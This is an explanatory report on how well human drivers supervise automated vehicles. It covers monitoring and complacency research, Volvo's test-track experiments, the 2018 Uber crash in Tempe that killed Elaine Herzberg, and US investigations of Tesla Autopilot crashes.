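Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had made a more precise objection in 2000. They argued that a miss doesn't show that someone was monitoring too little, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some events. Suppose an operator has good reason to check a gauge every 20 seconds and watch other instruments in between. If faults show on the gauge for five seconds each, the operator will catch about a quarter of them. A critic would have to show that the gauge needed checking more often before calling this operator complacent.

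Parasuraman and colleagues avoid the circularity because they changed the automation and measured the effect. But their experiment doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because one group can do worse than another without monitoring less than it should.

The harm rate is the same whether complacency is a personal failing or simply how sensible people divide their attention, but the explanation affects what a company should do next. Replacing the driver might solve the problem if it is a personal failing, but otherwise the replacement will probably start doing the same thing.

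### Drivers who look but do not act

Watching the road is also not enough if the driver has lost track of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies from process control, aviation and other supervisory work. They found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures.

*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) reports a more reassuring result. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths before a road scene appeared, and pressed a hand-held button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away affected neither the number of imminent hazards they detected nor their reaction time. Apparently an obvious danger straight ahead captures attention by itself. But participants knew they had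 to report hazards, while a driver in a partly automated car also has to realize that the car won't deal with the hazard.

Volvo Cars examined that problem in three experiments with 106 of its employees, none of whom were test drivers or worked on automation. Each sat at the wheel of an SUV that very reliably steered itself and kept its distance from a vehicle ahead on a test track, mostly at about 43 miles an hour. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane. The driver then had about three seconds to avoid it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a curve 14 seconds before the SUV would reach it.

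In the first experiment, Volvo told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself but asked them to supervise it. They received no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, while the driver looked at the center of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically in this experiment, so there were no collisions.

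For the second experiment, Volvo gave 16 drivers a two-page manual explaining that they were responsible for safety. A warning appeared if they looked away too long, and glances away from the road of more than eight seconds no longer occurred. Halfway through, the car drifted into the neighboring lane, and six drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, the car failed to brake for the garbage bag, and five drivers hit the bag despite having already experienced the drift. All five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

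The third experiment resembled the training and reminders a careful company might give its customers. Sixty drivers had half an hour of training, including videos, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. All of them received reminders to watch the road, and half also received reminders to hold the wheel. Sixteen drivers still hit the obstacle, including nine of the 30 who received hands-on-wheel reminders and seven of the 30 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

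Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to brake or steer around the obstacle, or had realized too late that it wouldn't, which suggests that half an hour of smooth driving influenced their expectations more than the training did.

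Of the four headings, this is closest to complacency, since the drivers trusted a machine that had worked well so far. The fit is imperfect because complacency normally means that people check the machine less, and these drivers were mostly watching. They often saw the obstacle but did not understand in time that they had to act. An eye-tracking camera would have rated many of them as attentive.

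The experiments are best taken as evidence that eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and clear instructions do not guarantee a response. The 28% is not an estimate of how often owners would crash on a highway, because the drivers knew they were in a study, on a track with no other traffic and with two test leaders in the car, and some thought that hitting the target probably wouldn't be dangerous. There was also no comparison group driving by hand, so the experiments don't show how many people would have hit a suddenly revealed garbage bag anyway.

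### From simulators to real roads

Most of the evidence about drivers comes from simulators. Of the 20 papers in *Underload on the Road*, only two used real roads. Biondi and colleagues had 22 people drive on a highway for an hour and press a button whenever they felt a small motor vibrate. The drivers responded more slowly when the car was partly automated than when they drove it themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Gaspar and Carney followed ten drivers and found that they spent less time looking at the road ahead with the automation on. Both results agree with most of the simulator work, but the samples were small, and neither experiment measured how often drivers missed a failure of the car.

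Simulator results are also mixed. Saxby and colleagues had a parked van pull out in front of the car, and drivers reacted more slowly if the car had been driving itself. Shen and Neyens found faster responses to critical events at Level 1, where the driver still either steers or controls speed, than at Level 2. But Louw and colleagues, with 30 participants and two critical events per drive, found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. Other teams asked drivers to look out for a certain billboard or for red cars, and found no significant slowing over the drive. Visual Expert, a human-factors specialist's website, therefore overstates the evidence as a whole when it calls it a nearly universal finding that people respond more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself, though this may be roughly right for sudden dangers.

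Some of the disagreement probably arises because attention is hard to measure without changing it. Frequent hazards can keep drivers alert, so an experiment with many hazards may hide the decline it was designed to measure. An experiment with only one or two hazards per person may produce too little data to detect a difference. A secondary task such as pressing a button provides more data, but it also gives bored drivers something to do, which may make them more alert.

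Real failures can be far rarer than experimental ones. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one vehicle on public roads that needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. In the foggy follow-up experiment, a dangerous car appeared on average every 38 or 75 seconds, more than a hundred times as often. The experiment could therefore overstate how alert people stay when monitoring automation on real roads. But few real hazards are visible for only a third of a second, so it may also overstate how many a driver would miss.

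Real danger might also keep people more alert than a simulator can, but it doesn't prevent every lapse. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines in wartime.

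## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the vehicle and did not brake until after the impact.

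The road was dry and had working streetlights. The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A brick path on the median there looked like a walkway, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. The situation was familiar to Uber's safety drivers, who told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing between intersections.

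The SUV logged what its software was doing, and a camera inside filmed Vasquez, so investigators could trace what each did almost second by second.

### The last six seconds

The SUV carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software then failed to respond correctly.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions, known as its tracking history, and a goal typical for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still work out from the pedestrian's movement that they were crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.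 It never classified the victim as a pedestrian. Each time her class changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object.

The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the SUV's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
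| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
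| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The SUV had slowed slightly before the impact because it was approaching a right turn at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

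At 3.9 seconds, the software had classified the object the same way twice in a row, so it had a little tracking history. But it assumed that a vehicle in the left lane would stay in it, so it predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the SUV. She was actually walking across the road toward the SUV's lane. A simpler program that ignored what the object was and extended its recent path might well have done better.

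The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Until a fifth of a second before impact, Vasquez could have learned of the problem only by looking at the road.

### What the software left to the operator

Uber had limited how hard its system could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or braking that built up faster than the system allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency. It then began a one-second delay in braking, which Uber called action suppression. During the delay, it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could use that second to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began.

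Uber wanted to prevent false alarms, in which the SUV would brake violently for something that wasn't there. This was a reasonable concern. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test vehicles 25 times in the previous year and a half, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of those crashes.

The system's behavior after the one-second pause is harder to defend. If it calculated that it could still avoid the crash within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

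The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began. Police tests showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, it would have needed about 88 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so immediate full braking might still have ended in a collision, but at a far lower speed.

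Accounts differ on when the system alerted Vasquez. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* places the alert during the suppression, while the NTSB's final report places it at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact. In its preliminary report, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, the agency had described Uber's policy: "The vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action."

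Vasquez could respond to a warning when it gave her enough time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. On Mill Avenue, she had to notice the failure on her own, which is much harder.

### Volvo's emergency brakes

The SUV came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians. Both shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The SUV's brake controller also could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's substitute was weaker in some respects than Volvo's system.

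Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems switched on. It ran 20 variations with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles, because Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the SUV slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear, even though the simulated driver did nothing. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

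The simulation assumed that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed and that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for detecting a person in a dark coat at night. Volvo was also assessing its own product, whose stated limit for avoiding or softening pedestrian collisions was 43 mph, almost exactly the SUV's speed.

However, the NTSB also cites a closed-course test in which Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove the same model at the crash speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The SUV either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The exact figure of 17 out of 20 deserves some caution, but the factory brakes would probably have helped a great deal, and they would not have depended on Vasquez looking up.

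### One operator instead of two

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded unusual events, such as software mistakes. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which let it run more vehicles with the same staff. Vasquez had started her training in the recording job and switched to working alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

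The NTSB accepts that the tablet made recording easier, but notes that the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The second person had also been a backup who might spot a hazard, and whose presence reminded the driver to do the job properly.

Removing the second person also weakened Uber's oversight. An inward-facing camera recorded each operator, but managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to see a violation.

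Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 operators using phones against company policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. It kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award in late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, criteria that didn't require anyone to check where she was looking.

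Uber's crash history gave little warning. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the automation on, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle, and two more were vandalism. A company that judged its drivers by this record could easily have concluded that they were doing well.

The NTSB attributes these decisions to Uber's inadequate safety culture, meaning its shared values and habits for handling risk. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber instead encouraged employees to follow company values such as "We look for the toughest challenges, and we push".

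Some of these failings did not contribute directly to the crash. Investigators found no evidence, for instance, that Vasquez was impaired or tired. The lack of a safety manager matters more because nobody was specifically responsible for working out what would happen if an operator looked away just as the software failed.

Arizona in effect accepted, without any evidence, that a human operator could serve as a backup. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that officials collected no safety information from the companies. Rules introduced shortly before the crash required a written statement from companies testing empty vehicles, but not from those that kept a person inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for managing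 operator inattention, and that experts review the plan before testing starts.

### Where the operator was looking

The inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez for the 39 minutes that the SUV spent on public roads before the crash. The SUV was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue, during the first lap.

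In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds. That left her about one second to see Herzberg, understand the danger and act.

The 34% figure doesn't measure how likely the operator was to miss a hazard, since someone who looks down for two seconds may still look up in time to deal with a hazard that takes four seconds to develop. But to argue that its testing was safe, Uber needed evidence that its operators were watching the road, and its own cameras were recording this operator often looking away.

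Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The camera had also filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before she left the garage. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

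Her lawyers later gave a different explanation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). They said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The phone's screen was outside the camera's view, so the video doesn't show what she was reading or watching. It does show that her eyes were off the road, which was just as dangerous even if she was reading a work message.

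### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The four-second figure is counted from the radar's first detection. But the SUV was still in a curve at that point, and drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so they might not have seen her yet. The two-second figure is therefore counted from 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the SUV came out of the curve 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the left through lane.

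The braking part of this estimate looks cautious. At 0.92 g, the SUV would stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. A driver could therefore have braked somewhat later than the estimate implies and still have stopped in time, if they braked as hard as possible from the start.

It is less certain when a driver would have seen her. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same SUV toward a colleague who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and had reason to expect a pedestrian. On the SUV's own video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the video makes the street look darker than it was. NTSB investigators visited at the same time of night and thought the streetlights were bright enough.

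In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that the safety driver's looking away made no difference to the outcome. Green points to the low light, the dark coat and bicycle, and a pedestrian approaching from the side where a driver would not expect one, and argues that people supervising automation respond more slowly than people driving. Green's website, Visual Expert, criticizes the Tempe police for ignoring this difference.

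This objection has some merit. Some drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments hit the obstacle even though they were looking straight ahead. The NTSB's estimate of the available time doesn't show that a person would have used it well. Someone who had spent 19 uneventful minutes watching the SUV drive itself might have spent two of the available seconds waiting for it to slow down.

But looking away could still have mattered. Most of Volvo's drivers did avoid the obstacle, and a driver who is watching has at least some chance of braking early enough to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez had almost no chance of doing so because she was looking away.

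### Vigilance, complacency or misconduct

A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for Vasquez's phone use, because the show was already playing when the SUV left for public roads, and the longest recorded glance came in the first half of the trip. Her ability to watch may also have declined, but the video can't show this because she wasn't watching continuously to begin with.

Complacency better explains Vasquez's distraction. According to the NTSB, she had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. (Green counts 72, because she was on her 73rd lap when the SUV crashed.) Someone who has watched the machine handle the same streets that many times has learned that looking away usually has no consequences. The agency calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

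This is plausible but unproven. Investigators could have tested it by comparing video from her first few laps with video from later ones, but the NTSB does not report such a comparison. If she had watched the road closely at first and looked down more as the trouble-free laps accumulated, that would be good evidence of complacency. If she had streamed shows from the first week, her experience with the automation would explain much less.

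The driver's inattention was also misconduct. Uber prohibited phone use behind the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal, and Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching video. The NTSB describes the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. This doesn't rule out complacency, since people can break a rule on purpose partly because they have learned from experience that it is safe.

A safety argument has to allow for all three problems because they call for different precautions. Rest breaks can help with a vigilance decrement. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one every two and a half hours, which is far too seldom to prevent a decline that sets in within half an hour. But more frequent breaks wouldn't stop someone who intends to watch television. To prevent that, a company needs a second person in the car or a camera that someone checks.

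Complacency is more awkward, because the driver may sincerely believe that they are watching closely enough, and replacing that driver may not help.

A company also can't leave misconduct out of its calculations just because its rules forbid it. The miss probability has to be based on how the company's drivers actually behave. After catching 18 operators with phones, Uber had good reason to include phone use in its estimate.

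### The dispute over the probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

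Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. The agency explains at length that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber gave Vasquez this task without effective safeguards, yet it names her behavior as the probable cause. Green thinks the agency followed a tradition of naming the event closest in time to the accident as the probable cause and treating earlier decisions as contributing factors. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors were also close in time, so the agency did not apply that rule consistently.

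Green considers Uber and Herzberg the major causes because both had more time and opportunity than Vasquez to prevent the crash. This is a sensible test for Uber, which had months to install safeguards. It works less well for Herzberg because, although she and Vasquez both made dangerous mistakes, only Vasquez was hired and trained to prevent such a crash.

Green also calls "automation complacency" a circular explanation, as other critics of the term have. That objection is weaker here than in many accidents because investigators did not have to infer from the crash that Vasquez was not monitoring the road. They had video of her eyes, including half an hour in which nothing went wrong. It is still uncertain why she looked away.

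Green also complains that the SUV failed to request a takeover in time, as a Level 3 car should. But Uber was developing a Level 4 system, and its safety drivers were there to catch failures that the software did not recognize. A timely alert would have been valuable, but Uber had not designed the safety driver's job to depend on one, which if anything makes its reliance on Vasquez more troubling.

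Part of the dispute concerns the purpose of a "probable cause". The NTSB is not supposed to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. More than half of its 19 findings concern Uber's technology, oversight or safety culture, but a reader who sees only the probable cause would learn that a distracted driver caused the crash and miss most of what a company running a similar test needs to know.

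Bruce Landsberg, then the agency's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that Vasquez had become complacent after so many successful trips, and that Uber had become complacent too when it removed the second operator because everything was going so well.

### The criminal cases and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

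At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, Newsday reports. Uber had also given her the second operator's recording work, but she had nothing to record in the final minutes, so that work doesn't explain why she was looking down. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out without a second employee made a crash inevitable. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether an attentive operator would have prevented the death.

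In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) had already used the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish finds the same pattern in news coverage of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the design of the systems they were struggling to control.

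Public attention turned to Vasquez soon after the police released video of her looking down. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Investigators had not yet explained the discarded tracking history or the suppressed braking.

In Elish's account, a company can create a moral crumple zone without intending to scapegoat anyone, by giving a person formal responsibility for a machine that the person can't fully control. If the machine fails in a way its designers allowed for, it has technically worked as intended, and only the human seems to have failed. Uber's system fits this description well, because it suppressed the brakes and sounded a late alert exactly as its engineers had specified.

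The concept fits Vasquez less well than it fits the Air France pilots, who were trying to save their aircraft. She had no control over the software or the staffing, but she did control where she looked, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for that. It is harder to justify criminally charging only her, when Uber had removed several of the safeguards that might have made her inattention harmless.

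This also affects how far to trust a company's safety argument. If the operator is likely to take most of the blame for a crash, the company has less reason to find out whether the operator can do the job. After Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests and Uber closed its Tempe operation, but these consequences came too late to make Uber check its videos before the crash.

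## Investigations of crashes with Tesla driver assistance

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise a product they have bought, whereas Uber paid safety drivers to supervise a prototype. Millions of Teslas have Autopilot. Its cruise control keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classifies both systems as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road at all times.

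Two US agencies have investigated crashes with these features. The NTSB determines the causes of selected crashes and makes recommendations, which it can't enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, looks for defects across whole fleets and can order recalls.

### How Autopilot checked for a driver

Until a recall in December 2023, Autopilot monitored drivers mainly through a sensor that measured torque, the slight turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no torque for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then added flashes and chimes, and finally switched off Autosteer for the rest of the trip. In 2021, Tesla also began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in cars that had one.

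Torque is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of attention because a torque sensor detects only that something is pulling on the wheel. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a text message, and an attentive driver with a light grip can set off a reminder.

### Williston, Mountain View and Culver City

On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the car driver to disengage from driving for so long, and it called steering-wheel torque a poor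 proxy for driver engagement.

The crash in Mountain View, California, happened on March 23, 2018, five days after the one in Tempe. Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle where a ramp splits from the freeway. The car sped up to about 71 mph and hit a barrier, killing the driver. Highway authorities had not repaired the barrier's crash cushion after an earlier collision. The sensor detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. The NTSB cited Autopilot's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

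On January 22, 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes. Autopilot accelerated toward its set speed, and the car hit a parked fire truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. Autopilot had been on for almost 14 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of that time. The NTSB again found that the driver was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot, and that its design permitted the driver to disengage from driving.

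In one crash, Autopilot did not respond to a crossing trailer. In another it steered toward a barrier, and in a third it accelerated toward a fire truck. The drivers' failures were much more alike. But the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, so these three can't show whether a pattern exists across the fleet.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA began a broader investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it expanded this into an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using onboard video, data logs and crash recorders. For the other 510, which Tesla had reported between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts,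 plus video and logs where Tesla could supply them.

News reports sometimes give 956 as the number of crashes that Autopilot caused, which is wrong. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. (These 489 include 75 crashes with a test version of FSD.) The other 467 fell into three types:

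| Type of crash | Number | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car struck a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of traction | 145 | The car slid out of its lane, for instance on a wet road |
| Inadvertent override | 111 | The driver unknowingly switched off Autosteer, and the car drifted off the road |

All the deaths in the 467 crashes occurred in frontal crashes, 13 of which killed a total of 14 people. The frontal crashes also injured 49 people.

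For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, longer than the two to four seconds that the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. NHTSA argues that even when the hazard appeared too late to avoid, prompt braking could have made the collision less severe.

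Investigators could also determine the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

NHTSA illustrates the problem with a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y traveling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as in Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Four months before the Warrenton crash, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a minor who was getting off a school bus, though both the bus and the minor would have been visible.

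The most damaging finding for Tesla's arrangement is that the drivers involved had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement, as checked by Autopilot, but most did little or nothing about the hazard until the last second. A company can't cite such a check as evidence that its drivers are watching, because drivers who miss obvious hazards also pass it.

NHTSA inferred from the drivers' late responses that they were not sufficiently engaged. This inference is reasonable for the group, but it doesn't establish where each driver was looking. Some may have seen the hazard and waited for the car to brake, as drivers did in Volvo's test-track experiments. Stricter checks on hands or eyes would help those drivers less than they would help someone reading a phone.

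Another weakness was that a driver who turned the wheel hard enough canceled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Engineers call this mode confusion, meaning that the driver is mistaken about which tasks the machine is still doing. This can happen even when the driver is looking straight ahead.

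NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot did more of the driving and was easy to switch on, but it had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. It also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed automatically. Losing Autosteer after each correction gives drivers a reason to stop making small corrections, which are a good way to stay involved. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

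### Avoidable crashes without a crash rate

EA22-002 is good evidence that attentive drivers could have avoided many crashes or made them less severe. It can't show how often drivers crash while using Autopilot, or whether they crash more with it than without it.

One reason is that investigators looked only at crashes, so the data leave out every driver who noticed a hazard and braked in time. Suppose two groups of drivers each face 100,000 hazards that Autopilot can't handle, and one group misses 10 while the other misses 10,000. Both groups' crash files would probably contain mostly drivers who braked late or not at all, because drivers who brake early tend not to crash. The 82% figure is therefore not the probability that a driver misses a hazard, which could be tiny or alarmingly high. Investigators also had no comparison group of people driving by hand, who sometimes brake too late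 for things they should have seen.

The crash count is also incomplete. Tesla's cars report crashes over the cellular network, so they can't send a report if there is no signal or the impact damages the antenna. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, and it identified Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data system had missed.

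Incomplete reporting by other manufacturers could make Tesla look worse in a simple count of crashes. Most of the others that NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so they may miss some that Tesla would have detected automatically. NHTSA says that differences in reporting do not fully explain the gap between Tesla and the others, and that it relied on the circumstances of the crashes instead of comparing raw counts.

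Calculating a crash rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven with Autopilot on, preferably broken down by road type. The published analysis includes no such figures.

Public data can leave the role of driver assistance unclear even in a single crash. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway, hit a tree and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". But companies must report a crash if such a system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The entry therefore shows that the system was on at some point in those 30 seconds, but not whether it steered the car off the road, failed to prevent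 a human error or was no longer on when the car left the road.

### Tesla's position and its safety statistics

Tesla's view is that Autopilot is safe when drivers use it as instructed, and that drivers are responsible for doing so. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla agreed to the 2023 recall but made clear that it did not accept NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring. Tesla did acknowledge in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA treats this as agreement with its conclusion, but the wording is narrower because Tesla described the problem as misuse by drivers.

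Tesla also publishes crash rates that favor Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas not using it, and one per 702,000 miles for US driving in general. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The rule is sensible because it keeps the company from excluding crashes in which the system switched off just before the collision.

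These statistics include mileage, which NHTSA's analysis lacks. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas also avoids the bias from older cars that inflated FSD's advantage in the industry figures discussed earlier. But people have mostly used Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets, and a driver may switch it off when the road gets difficult. Where and when people use Autopilot could therefore partly explain a sixfold difference in crash rate between miles driven with and without it.

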